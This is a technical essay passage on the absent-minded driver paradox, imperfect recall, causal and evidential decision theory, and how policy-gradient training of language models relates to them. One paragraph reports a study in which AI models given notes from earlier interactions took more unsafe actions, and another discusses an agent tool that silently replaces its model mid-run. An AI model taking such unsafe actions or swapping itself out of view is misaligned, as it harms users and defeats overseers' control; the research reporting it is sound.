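Both actions are worth 8/5, so the test gives the driver no reason at the intersection to randomise at 2/3 rather than simply exit. He needs the plan for that. If he can't randomise, as a language model can't under greedy decoding, no plan available to him is action-optimal. If he plans to drive on, a one-off exit is worth 2 instead of 1, and if he plans to exit, a one-off decision to drive on is worth 4 instead of 0. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein say that the paradox appears in full in this version, and they see no reason why a definition of rational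 behaviour must assume that people have randomising devices.

Gilboa reaches the same policy by describing the problem differently. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that an information set should never contain two decision points on one path, and that a proper formulation can avoid this. It replaces the driver with two agents who have the same payoff. Chance decides which of them acts first, with equal odds, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both continue with probability q, a given agent acts first in half of all runs and second in a further q/2, so an agent who has to act is first with probability 1/(1 + q). Frequency beliefs thus follow from ordinary probability theory, and the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike has q = 2/3.

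The new description isn't quite equivalent to the old one. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, Gilboa's game has another equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which the driver can't achieve. The two-call example has the same payoff when the program labels the calls A and B in random order, because in both cases the agents can use their names to behave differently. Piccione and Rubinstein also doubt that anyone would think of the drive home as a game between two selves.

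In *More Absentmindedness* (1997), Lipman considers Gilboa's argument essentially the same as that of Aumann and colleagues. Later work has largely adopted it as a working assumption. Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, assume that a player deciding at one information set cannot influence the actions chosen at others and will keep to the policy at later decision points. They also have a practical motive, since even an approximately best plan is hard to compute, and policies that pass a test based on these assumptions are a more modest target.

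In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a case where the best plan is not action-optimal, but the case requires dropping the assumption that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. For example, a driver might recognise the first intersection when he is there but be unable to rule it out at the second. A language model's decision points don't have this structure when classified by their inputs, because each computation has exactly one input.

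### Deciding for more than this visit

In other replies, the driver controls more than one action but less than the whole future. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, lets a decision-maker change the present action and the behaviour planned for information sets that the original plan would never reach, because the decision-maker uses the plan to form beliefs as well as to choose actions. Someone who sees nothing unexpected will assume that everything so far has gone according to plan.

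In Battigalli's example, which has no absentmindedness, a player can take 3 at once or enter a gamble in which chance picks l or r and she sees the result. She can then leave with 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the result and has to choose Left or Right. Left pays 5 after l, Right pays 6 after r, and a wrong choice pays 0. The best plan is to gamble, leave after l, and after r go on and choose Right, for an average of 4. If the result is l, going on and choosing Left would pay 5 instead of 2, but the player would not choose Left. She will have forgotten the result by then, and because she will see nothing that departs from the plan, she will infer that chance picked r, choose Right and get 0. To change that later choice she would need a way to change her later beliefs, and Battigalli says that this would be a different decision problem.

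The driver has only one information set, and every plan reaches it, so Battigalli's extra freedom doesn't help him. He stays at 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept this reasoning for teams whose members communicate badly, but they add that a decision-maker who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. For example, an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but able to send word to open fire. Similarly, a language model's summary can omit the evidence for a conclusion and still contain the instruction "choose Left".

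Halpern, another contributor to the 1997 exchange, lets the driver revise his whole strategy, but only on his first visit to the information set. The driver then knows that the whole trip is ahead of him, so he faces the same calculation as in the bar and gets 2/3 again. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to justify. A driver who wants to change his plan can perhaps infer that he is at the first intersection, since he would have changed it at the first opportunity. But then a driver who is content with his plan should also be able to draw inferences, and being content doesn't rule out that he is at the second intersection.

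Halpern and Pass give a better reason in a later paper, *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014). If reaching the information set is enough to trigger a review, then the review must happen when the decision-maker first gets there. On this reading, "first visit only" describes how the reviewing procedure works, and the driver doesn't have to infer anything from his own wishes.

Lipman discusses the alternative in which the driver expects the strategy he picks now to govern both this intersection and any later one, which is the assumption behind 4/9. Lipman also objects to the idea that there is a single correct way to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees its situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree. Aumann and colleagues had written as if a driver would need wizardry to control what he does at the next intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should assume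 that changing his action now has no bearing on what he will do later in identical circumstances. They find both assumptions plausible but neither compelling.

A further reply, *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, accepts that the driver values his strategy differently at an intersection, at 8/5 instead of 4/3, even though he always expected to get there. It points out that this change doesn't by itself give him a reason to abandon the strategy.

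### What a sampled token settles

The dispute about the driver is about what a person can resolve to do. The corresponding facts about a language model are easier to establish. Suppose the model in the two-call example answers CONTINUE on the first call. This guarantees a second call but has no effect on the answer there, because the program wipes the context and the model makes a new random draw. Aumann and colleagues' assumption is therefore correct for sampled answers.

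Unlike the draw itself, the probability behind it is the same whenever the input is the same. If the model gave CONTINUE a probability of 1/3 on this input, it would have to do so on both calls, including one that is already over. This is a recurring deviation, a change that applies at every visit to the information set, past and future. V(p) gives its effect on the whole run and is highest at p = 2/3.

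The 4/9 driver changes his rule for this visit and later ones, but his chance of having reached the second intersection is still calculated from the old rule. In the plain two-call example, neither a token nor the weights can do this. Choosing a token doesn't change the rule for later calls, and different weights would have changed the earlier call as well.

| What the driver can change at an intersection | Continue probability he has no reason to change | Value from the bar | Counterpart in the two-call example |
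|---|---|---|---|
| His action at this visit | 2/3 | 4/3 | One sampled answer |
| That action, and behaviour at information sets his plan never reaches | 2/3 | 4/3 | One sampled answer, since the only input is one the plan reaches |
| His rule for the whole trip, on the first visit only | 2/3 | 4/3 | A value of p set on the first call and applied to both |
| His rule for this visit and later ones | 4/9 | 32/27 | A new model or program installed partway through the run |

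Piccione and Rubinstein's question about evidence also has a fairly definite answer here. If we know p, the model's answering STOP on one call is no evidence about its answer on another, because the draws are independent. If we don't know p, one answer is some evidence about the other. Under greedy decoding, we can infer one answer from the other with certainty. None of this means that one answer causes the other.

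If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the input changes partway through a call. The model might write "this is probably the first call" in one call and "better to stop here" in another, so the contexts differ by the time it answers, and the original information set has split into many. But the model draws its reasoning from the same distribution on both calls, so the reasoning is no more informative about position than the random serial numbers were. Averaged over everything the model might write, the chance of CONTINUE is the same on each call, and the best expected payoff is still 4/3. If the model writes "always stop from now on" in its reasoning, that sentence affects the current answer but is lost with the context when the call ends.

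If the program keeps the reasoning, the first call can influence the second by writing a resolution such as "first call done, stop next time". But that text also distinguishes the two calls, as a call number would, so it removes the driver's problem.

Experiments on agents with memory show how strong that influence can be. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested five Claude models in 200 scenarios about confirmation, giving each model notes or transcripts from its own earlier interactions. With notes, every model took more unsafe actions than it did with no memory, and the rate ranged from about 5% for Claude Fable 5 to about 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across a wider set of models and categories, raw transcripts led to fewer unsafe actions than notes in 57 of 58 comparisons. The weights were the same with and without the notes, so the earlier interactions affected the models' actions through the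 text they left in the input.

The opposite case arises when an agent forgets its own actions. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) had models play Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid, with a memory that either kept or dropped the record of earlier shots. In the condition that gave the models no information to work from, a Claude Opus model hit 0.375 ship cells per game and a Llama model hit 2.6. The paper attributes the poor result of Claude, the stronger model, to repetition. A model would be expected to repeat shots if it strongly preferred one cell and had no record of having tried it. Each condition used only eight boards, however, so the exact gap between the models is only a rough estimate.

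### A program that can replace itself

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein describe a case in which one act does control later ones. The driver carries a program that computes the rational strategy for problems like his, and he runs it at each intersection. After the program gives its answer, he can type Y to have it carry out that answer, or N to have it erase itself and install another program, which continues with a stated probability p* at every intersection from then on.

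One would expect a rational strategy to deserve a Y whatever p* is. But suppose the program recommends 2/3 and the driver believes that he has typed Y at any earlier intersection. Typing Y is worth 8/5. From the formula for a change that covers this visit and later ones, typing N is worth

8/5 + 6p*/5 − 9p*²/5,

which is more than 8/5 for every p* between 0 and 2/3. The best offer is p* = 1/3, worth 9/5. Only a program that recommends 4/9 is safe against every such offer. Piccione and Rubinstein don't regard this as proof that 4/9 is the rational choice, and remark that it is easy to invent another test that 4/9 would fail.

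It matters how often the driver accepts. Suppose the program offers p* = 1/3 at every intersection and he types N with probability a each time. A calculation from the same payoffs gives the value of this policy in the bar as

4/3 + a/3 − 2a²/3.

A driver who always types N earns only 1, because he switches at the first intersection and uses the worse rule throughout. But one who types N a quarter of the time earns 11/8, slightly more than the supposed limit of 4/3. He can beat the limit because the installed program acts as a memory. A switch changes how the car behaves afterwards, so the two intersections no longer have to share a rule. If he could also drive on now and install "always exit" for next time, he would get home on every trip.

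Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, build this into the decision problem. At each intersection, the driver has a small probability ε of being able to reconsider. He can do so only once, and he remembers having done it, so his situation after reconsidering is a separate information set with its own rule. As ε shrinks towards zero, the best plan made in the bar approaches continuing with probability 2/3 ordinarily and 1/3 after reconsidering, so the two numbers that seemed to conflict are now parts of one plan. If the driver doesn't remember reconsidering, the later intersection goes back into the ordinary information set, and the analysis returns to one-off deviations.

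An agent built on a language model could have a tool that replaces the model, or its standing instructions, for the rest of the run. One output would then govern every later call, so the assumption behind 4/9 could hold, but only if later calls couldn't detect the replacement. If new instructions appear in the input, later calls can detect the switch. If the system silently sends later calls to a different model, the input may look the same, but the same weights no longer make every choice.

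### Algorithmic models of the player

Piccione and Rubinstein end their reply by agreeing with the economist Ken Binmore that the right approach will remain mysterious "until we have satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study". Such a model would specify what the player stores, when it reconsiders, and what a decision changes.

In Halpern and Pass's 2014 paper, each player chooses a Turing machine, an idealised computer program, to play on their behalf. The machine's running time or memory use may reduce the player's utility. Its internal state determines its information set, so a player who picks a machine with fewer states has chosen to forget. Reconsidering means switching to another machine at some state partway through the computation. If the switch doesn't change the utility lost to computation on runs that never reach that state, a strategy that is stable in advance is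 also stable under reconsideration.

This result depends on the machine reviewing its strategy when it first reaches a state. Halpern and Pass also imagine a person who looks in at a random step, sees only the current state, and decides whether to switch machines. The driver's problem then returns, and in some cases no strategy is stable. An engineer would be in this position if they checked on an agent at a random moment, saw an input that recurs during the run, and could swap the model for the rest of the run.

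A language model with the program around it meets much of Binmore's demand. The input determines the information set, the weights turn it into probabilities, and the program's rules determine what later calls receive. The writer Sloan argues that "the model" is the forward pass, the single computation that turns a context into probabilities for the next token. On that view, many short-lived agents produce a response, much as in Gilboa's game. But the code is equally compatible with treating the whole run as one agent, because it specifies what each step can affect but not whose decision the step is.

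The code also doesn't show a point at which the model forms a belief about its position and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, and there is some evidence against assuming one. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) scored models at each decision in games with hidden information. The models' stated beliefs covered at most 29% of the distance from a uniform guess to the correct probabilities, and did worse than beliefs that were never updated. The models also sometimes chose the same action whatever the state of the game.

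The test for one-off deviations also assumes that the driver knows what he would do at the other intersection. A model trained to predict other people's behaviour may mispredict its own. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) found that such models choose actions as if their own later actions will be poor, which makes them too cautious. In the two-call example, a model that predicted its other call would continue 90% of the time would do best to answer STOP now. If it did so on every call, it would stop at the first and score 0. Retraining the models on their own actions corrected the mistake, because they then learned to predict their own behaviour.

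## Beliefs about position and the choices they support

When the driver tested the plan of driving on with probability 2/3 for one-off deviations, he counted visits, which gave the first intersection a credence of 3/5. If he counts trips instead, his credence is 2/3, and the same test favors driving on more often than the best plan does. Whether he keeps to the plan therefore depends on both how he forms his beliefs and what he thinks he can change.

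### Counting visits and counting trips

Suppose 900 drivers set out, each with a continue probability of 2/3. All 900 reach the first intersection and about 600 reach the second. That makes 1,500 visits, and 900 of them, or 3/5, are to the first intersection. This is frequency belief, which Piccione and Rubinstein define as the long-run proportion of visits that fall at each point when someone faces the same problem again and again. For a decision point h in an information set I,

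credence in h = P(reaching h) / (sum of P(reaching h′) over every point h′ in I).

For the driver, this gives the first intersection the familiar credence of 1/(1 + p).

Path belief starts from whole trips. Of the 900 drivers, 300 exit at once and make one visit, while 600 make two. Each driver counts once, so those with two visits count as half a driver at each intersection. The first intersection gets 300 + 300 = 600 out of 900, or 2/3. In general, a run z that passes through I has credence

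P(z) / P(reaching I),

and each of its visits to I gets an equal share. For the driver, the first intersection gets all of the 1 − p for trips that end there and half of the p for trips that go on, which is 1 − p/2.

Piccione and Rubinstein call the two rules consistency and Z-consistency. Later papers call them generalized thirding and generalized double halving, after the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) uses this problem to compare the rules. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and erase her memory of each awakening. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Thirders answer 1/3, because a third of all awakenings follow heads. Halfers answer 1/2, because she already knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing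 new.

Piccione and Rubinstein also point out that whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he does, whereas a state of the world in Savage's standard theory of decision doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

The two beliefs are the same whenever no run visits an information set more than once. Where they differ, Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about which is right. One attraction of path belief, which they credit to their commentators Grove and Halpern, is that the driver values the plan of 2/3 at 4/3 both in the bar and on the road. Under frequency belief, the plan's value rises to 8/5 once he reaches an intersection. But 300 of the 600 drivers counted at the first intersection under path belief are about to exit. Oddly, a driver who learned that he was there would therefore have to expect to exit with probability 1/2, although his randomising device gives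 exiting a probability of 1/3.

### Causal and evidential evaluation

The argument about what the driver controls resembles an older philosophical argument about Newcomb's problem, which is the starting point of *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). In this problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A powerful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one. Otherwise, the opaque box is empty.

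Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. Taking both boxes can't change what is in the opaque one and always yields $1,000 more, so the agent should take both. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect, given that they take it. Someone who takes only the opaque box should expect to find a million dollars, so the agent should take only that one.

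Tewolde and colleagues (2023) apply causal and evidential decision theory to imperfect recall. A causal driver considers deviating only at the current visit to an information set, while an evidential driver considers deviating at every visit to it, because he takes a change of mind here as evidence of the same change at the others. His behaviour at other information sets stays the same.

### Four combinations

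Either theory can be combined with either belief, which gives four tests of a policy. A policy passes a test if the theory recommends no change to a driver who follows it and holds the beliefs that go with it. The table shows the continue probability that passes each test and the expected payoff, calculated at the bar. The figures in the last two rows are new calculations from Piccione and Rubinstein's payoffs.

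| Evaluation | Belief | Continue probability | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Frequency | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Evidential | Path | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Causal | Path | about 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Evidential | Frequency | about 0.528 | 1.275 |

Consider a causal driver with path beliefs who continues with probability q at other visits. At the first intersection, exiting pays 0 and driving on pays 4(1 − q) + q, so driving on is better by 4 − 3q. At the second, driving on pays 1 and exiting pays 4, so driving on is worse by 3. With credences of 1 − q/2 and q/2, his expected gain from driving on is

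(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − 3q/2 = 4 − 13q/2 + 3q²/2.

At q = 2/3 the gain is 1/3, because driving on is worth 5/3 and exiting is worth 4/3. He would rather drive on than randomise, so the best plan fails, as Piccione and Rubinstein also note. The gain is zero when 3q² − 13q + 8 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is

q = (13 − √73)/6 ≈ 0.743.

When visits are tested one at a time, path belief gives too little weight to the second intersection, where exiting is better than continuing. The resulting probability of continuing is therefore too high.

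An evidential driver with frequency beliefs makes the opposite mistake. He considers using p at every visit, and he gives double weight to trips with two visits. The home and motel trips both have two, so his expected payoff is

(2 × 4p(1 − p) + 2 × p²)/(1 + p) = 2V(p)/(1 + p),

which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.528. He has counted the second visit twice, once in his beliefs and once by assuming that his choice applies there too. This isn't the calculation that led to 4/9, because here the driver works out new credences for every p he considers.

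If the evidential driver has path beliefs, each trip counts once. His expected payoff at the intersection is then exactly V(p), and he chooses 2/3. This works only if he assigns credences to whole trips. If he used path belief only to find his credence in each intersection and then applied his device's probabilities from there, he would get a different answer because of the odd consequence described above.

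### The best plan passes both matched tests

The agreement in the first two rows extends beyond the absent-minded driver problem. Tewolde and colleagues prove that in any finite decision problem with imperfect recall, every planning-optimal policy passes the evidential test with path beliefs, and every policy that passes that test also passes the causal test with frequency beliefs. They credit the result to Oesterheld and Conitzer.

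With path beliefs, a policy passes the evidential test if the decision-maker cannot raise the expected payoff of the whole run by changing the probabilities at one information set while keeping the rest of the policy fixed. An optimal policy passes because no such change can improve it.

For the second half, suppose a policy fails the causal test, so that switching from action a to action b at a single visit would raise the expected payoff under frequency beliefs. Moving a tiny amount of probability from a to b at every visit has a total effect almost exactly equal to the sum of the one-off effects, as with the slope of V. The payoff therefore rises, and the policy fails the evidential test too.

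A plan can pass either test without being the best plan. The causal test checks changes at one visit at a time, so it can miss an improvement that requires changing the action at two visits in the same run. The evidential test catches that improvement if both visits belong to one information set, but it can miss one that requires simultaneous changes at two information sets. The driver has only one information set, so in his problem the evidential test with path beliefs accepts only the best plan. The two tests coincide in problems without absentmindedness.

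The best plan is hard to compute, but a policy that passes one of the tests can be easier to find. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), an algorithm can find in polynomial time a policy that passes the causal test to within a moderate margin. The same holds for the evidential test if the number of actions at each information set has a fixed limit.

### Bets against a mismatched driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main argument against path belief is a money pump, a series of bets that someone accepts one by one and loses money on average. In their example, chance picks L or R with equal odds. The decision-maker reaches the information set once after L and, if they always continue, twice after R. At every visit, someone offers them a bet that wins $1.10 if chance picked L and loses $1 if it picked R.

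Path belief gives L a credence of 1/2, so each bet appears to gain 5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral decision-maker accepts every time. Half the time they gain $1.10, and half the time they lose $1 twice, for an average loss of 45 cents. Frequency belief gives L a credence of 1/3, so each bet appears to lose 30 cents on average, and they refuse.

The pump works only if the decision-maker values each bet separately, as causal decision theory recommends. An evidential decision-maker with the same path beliefs would reason that accepting now means accepting at every visit. They would value this at half of $1.10 minus half of $2, a loss of 45 cents, and refuse. So the argument is a good reason not to combine path belief with one-off deviations, but it doesn't count against path belief by itself.

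Conitzer reaches a more general result for what he calls additive games. In these games, an agent's actions don't affect how many decisions follow or what the agent knows when making them, and each action contributes separately to the payoff. A causal decision-maker with frequency beliefs always gets the highest planning value in such a game, while one with halfer beliefs sometimes doesn't. This is stronger than the result about the two matched tests, because here passing the causal test guarantees an optimal policy. The driver's problem isn't additive, since exiting at the first intersection removes the second decision.

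Conitzer's paper also gives a simple case where an evidential decision-maker with frequency beliefs chooses the worse option. Beauty chooses Left or Right at each awakening. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 at each awakening if it landed tails. Judged in advance, always choosing Left is worth 5/2 and always choosing Right is worth 2. But when she wakes, she values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, because she counts the second tails awakening twice, once in the probability and again in the payoff. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining evidential decision theory with frequency beliefs against objections of this kind.

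Even the evidential test with path beliefs depends on an assumption about what counts as evidence. Suppose the coin can also land on its edge, and the three outcomes are equally likely. Beauty wakes in situation A after heads, in situation B after tails, and once in each after an edge. She can tell A from B, but they are otherwise alike. Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and Right pays 2 per awakening after an edge. Before the toss, the expected payoff is 2 for always choosing Left and 4/3 for always choosing Right.

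When Beauty wakes in the first situation, she gives heads and edge a credence of 1/2 each. If her choice is evidence only about that situation, Left has an expected value of 3/2 and Right has an expected value of 1, so she correctly chooses Left. But the second situation is so similar that her choice seems to be evidence about it too. Right then yields 4 after an edge, which raises its expected value to 2, and she wrongly chooses Right. Conitzer's companion paper, *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (2015), uses evidence of this kind to construct bets that guarantee a loss for both evidential halfers and evidential thirders.

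Tewolde and colleagues avoid the problem by holding behaviour at other information sets fixed. A language model may not meet that condition, because a change in the weights that affects its answer to one prompt will often affect its answer to another prompt that differs by one word.

Conitzer warns against treating payoffs as proof that a belief is correct. Someone who thinks red comes up two-thirds of the time at roulette may bet on it and win, but the belief is still false. The bets test whether a belief and a way of evaluating choices work together.

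### Fitting beliefs to the best plan

Cooper and colleagues ask how far a causal decision-maker can get by changing only their beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might work by running a simulation of the agent, and the agent can't tell whether they are the simulation. If they are, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it. With a credence of 1/2 in each possibility, taking one box is better by

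0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

so causal decision theory now recommends it.

Other parts of the world can depend on the agent in more complicated ways. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea has to decide whether to cooperate with her twin, Theodora, who will make a similar decision twice without remembering the first time. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora does so with probability

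F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3.

The same formula would result if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Two decisions would then involve six simulations, so a Dorothea who used frequency beliefs would give herself a 1/7 chance of being real and a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. With those beliefs, her best plan passes the causal test.

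The approach works in general if other parts of the world respond smoothly (differentiably) to changes in the agent's policy and each action is a separate random draw. The best plan then passes the causal test under suitably altered beliefs, although worse plans may pass too. If the response can jump, there are cases in which no reasonable theory of belief makes the best plan pass every time. The approach can also fail if the actions are not separate draws.

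Language models can break both conditions. Under greedy decoding, the output switches from always STOP to always CONTINUE when the probability of CONTINUE passes 1/2. If a program samples with the same random seed on both calls, identical inputs give identical answers, so the draws are no longer separate.

### Which pairing fits a language model

Suppose a developer logs many runs of the two-call example, with identical inputs on both calls and p = 2/3. New weights that change p are a recurring deviation, so the developer should use the evidential calculation with path beliefs, which compares weights by their average score per run.

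A researcher might instead want to know the effect of changing a single answer. They could pick a call from the log at random, replace its answer with CONTINUE or STOP, and let the run go on from there. This is a one-off deviation, because each call has its own draw. If every call in the log is equally likely to be picked, this is the causal calculation with frequency beliefs, in which 3/5 of the picks are first calls and both replacements score 8/5 on average.

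Both pairings therefore describe the same model correctly, but they apply to different questions about it. The mismatched pairings correspond to easy mistakes in analyzing a log. If the researcher picks a run first and then one of its calls, two-thirds of the picks are first calls. CONTINUE then scores 5/3 on average and STOP scores 4/3, so the model seems to stop too often even though its policy is already the best available. If the developer gives every call its run's score and averages over calls instead of runs, the best policy appears to be p ≈ 0.528.

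In ordinary generation, no input recurs within a run, so the two beliefs agree, the two kinds of deviation agree, and the choice of pairing makes no difference.

These calculations apply whether or not the model has any belief about its position. The credences are proportions of calls in a log, and they would be the same if a weighted coin produced the answers. Even if the model wrote that it was 90% sure this was the first call, the share of first calls in the log would still be 1/(1 + p).

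## What policy-gradient training optimises

Comparing two sets of weights on the two-call example means averaging scores over whole runs, while testing a single replaced answer means counting visits. Training involves both, because an update changes the weights, and so the answer probabilities at every call, but is computed from single tokens and the rewards that followed them. The two calculations are related through their slopes.

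### The slope of the planning value

The planning value of a policy is its expected payoff judged before the run starts. It is a sum over all possible runs, in which each run contributes its payoff multiplied by the probability of every action along the way. Suppose the probability of action a at information set I rises by a tiny amount while every other probability stays fixed. A run that takes a at I twice contains that probability twice. The product rule of calculus then gives two terms, one per visit, and in each term the other visit keeps its old probability. Grouping the terms by decision point gives

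∂V/∂P(a | I) = sum over h in I of P(reaching h) × U(a at h),

where U(a at h) is the expected payoff of taking a at h and following the policy afterwards.

Each term describes a one-off deviation, because the action changes at one visit and nowhere else. The weights P(reaching h) are those of frequency belief, except that they add up to the expected number of visits instead of to 1. So

∂V/∂P(a | I) = (expected number of visits to I) × (expected payoff of a one-off choice of a at I, under frequency belief).

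Tewolde and colleagues prove this as a lemma and trace it to Piccione and Rubinstein and to later work by Oesterheld and Conitzer.

The driver's numbers confirm it. Driving on is better than exiting by 4 − 3p at the first intersection and worse by 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. The total is

(4 − 3p) + p × (−3) = 4 − 6p,

which is the slope of V(p) = 4p − 3p². At p = 2/3 he expects 5/3 visits, and each action is worth 8/5 at an intersection. Both partial derivatives are therefore 5/3 × 8/5 = 8/3, and the slope, which is their difference, is zero.

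A change in the weights is a recurring deviation because it applies at every visit. Adding up the effects of changing one visit at a time leaves out the interaction between the changes at the first and second visits. That interaction shrinks with the square of the change, so for very small changes the choice between causal and evidential evaluation makes no practical difference.

Policy-gradient training weights each decision point by how often it is reached. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the example of a decision point that a player reaches with a small probability ε, where the better action would earn 1 more. A player already at that point would gain 1 by switching, but the expected gain from the start of the game is only ε. Training follows the expected gain from the start. If an input comes up in one run out of a thousand, the gradient there is a thousandth of what a decision-maker at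 that input would gain, so a poor choice can persist for a long time.

### The policy gradient with repeated inputs

Training adjusts weights, not probabilities directly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write out the standard derivation of the policy gradient for language models. For a single prompt it is

gradient of V = average over runs of [R × sum over steps t of the gradient of log P(token t | context t)].

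The probability of a run is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token. Liu and colleagues assume full context, so no input recurs within a run, but the derivation doesn't need this assumption, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms even when two factors are equal.

If an input recurs, the sum has one term for each visit, which is how frequency belief enters. Grouping the terms by input and averaging over runs gives the slope identity again, multiplied by the rate at which each probability changes with the weights. The training algorithm therefore doesn't need to record which inputs were repeats or estimate whether a call was the first or the second.

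### Stationary points and action-optimal policies

Gradient methods stop where no small change improves the planning value to first order. When the variables have limits, as probabilities do, this is called a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. For a policy to be at a KKT point, all the actions it sometimes takes at a given information set must have the same partial derivative, and no unused action there may have a larger one.

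By the identity, the partial derivative for each action at an information set is that action's one-off payoff multiplied by the number of visits to the set. The number of visits is the same for every action, so comparing derivatives is the same as comparing one-off payoffs, and Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the KKT points are exactly the action-optimal policies. Neither definition imposes a condition at an information set that the policy never reaches.

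The driver's only stationary point is therefore p = 2/3. In larger problems a stationary point can be much worse than the best plan.

Tewolde and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding such points on 61 decision problems with imperfect recall. A commercial solver that looks for the true best plan failed on all but tiny problems, while gradient methods worked on much larger ones. Regret matching, another family of algorithms, shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. It was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent and reached values at least as high.

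The equivalence assumes that the probabilities at different information sets can vary independently. Shared weights make them depend on each other, so a zero gradient with respect to the weights doesn't guarantee that every choice is action-optimal.

### One update on the two-call example

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, samples runs, multiplies each run's reward by the sum of the gradients of its log-probabilities, and moves the weights in the average direction. Suppose the model in the two-call example has a single weight θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and starts at θ = 0, so p = 1/2. The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p = 1/2 for each CONTINUE and −p = −1/2 for each STOP. The following figures come from the driver's payoffs.

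| Run | Probability | Reward | Sum of log-gradients | Contribution to the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| CONTINUE, STOP | 1/4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CONTINUE, CONTINUE | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

The expected update is 1/4 times the learning rate. This matches the slope of V with respect to θ, since V has slope 1 in p at p = 1/2 and p rises there by 1/4 per unit of θ. With a learning rate of 1, the expected update raises p from 0.5 to about 0.562 and the planning value from 1.25 to about 1.30.

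At p = 1/2, where p is the probability of CONTINUE, the run with the highest reward contributes nothing to the expected update, because it contains one CONTINUE and one STOP on the same input and their effects cancel. The whole expected update comes from the run with reward 1. At p = 2/3, runs with reward 4 contribute 8/27 towards STOP and runs with reward 1 contribute 8/27 towards CONTINUE, so the expected update is zero. An actual update uses a finite sample, so p will keep moving a little around 2/3.

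Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, to reduce this noise. Liu and colleagues show why this doesn't change the expected update. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so the log-gradients average to zero, and multiplying them by a constant keeps that average at zero. With a baseline of 1.25, the contributions in the table become 5/16, 0 and −1/16, which still add up to 1/4. The largest contribution now comes from runs that stop at once, which score below average.

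The identity also depends on using the run's real reward. A standard alternative described by Liu and colleagues trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward from each state, and uses it to judge each token. On the two-call example, a value model that receives only the input must give the same number v at both calls. Take the extreme case, in which training replaces everything after the next step with v. Choosing CONTINUE on the first call then appears to be worth v, whatever the second call really pays. If the value model learns in the same one-step way, v settles at 4p − 3p². The apparent advantage of CONTINUE, summed over both calls, is

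v − 3p = p − 3p²,

so the policy rests at p = 1/3, where it earns only 1. With full context the value model can tell the two situations apart, and this error disappears.

### What the surrogate objective leaves out

Generating responses is slow, so developers often use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that produced the batch. Importance sampling can correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a long response, this ratio is the product of thousands of token ratios and can be enormous or almost zero.

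Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and its relatives therefore maximise a surrogate objective, which weights each token by its own ratio only:

L(new policy) = average over old runs of [sum over t of (new P(token t) / old P(token t)) × A(t)].

The advantage A(t) measures how much better the token does than the old policy's average choice at that point. The earlier tokens came from the old policy, and the advantage is defined as if the later ones will too. Each term therefore evaluates a deviation at one token only, and the surrogate adds up the terms as if the deviations didn't interact.

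Suppose the old policy has p = 1/2 and the new one always continues. On the first call, CONTINUE is worth 2.5 if the second call follows the old policy. The old average is 1.25, so the gain is 1.25. Half of the old runs reach the second call, where CONTINUE earns 1 instead of an average of 2.5, so the loss is 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. The surrogate predicts a payoff of

1.25 + 1.25 − 0.75 = 1.75.

The true payoff of always continuing is 1. The prediction exceeds even 4/3, the highest payoff any policy can achieve when the two inputs are identical. *Imperfect-Recall Games* warns that the causal calculation can give such unreasonable values far from the current policy, because it is only a first-order approximation.

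Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive the same approximation in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* by writing each token ratio as 1 + δ, multiplying the ratios together, and dropping every term that contains two or more δs. This replaces the exact weight of a run, which is the product of its ratios, with 1 plus the sum of the δs. In the example, δ is +1 for CONTINUE and −1 for STOP.

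| Run | Probability under the old policy | Reward | Exact weight | First-order weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CONTINUE, STOP | 1/4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
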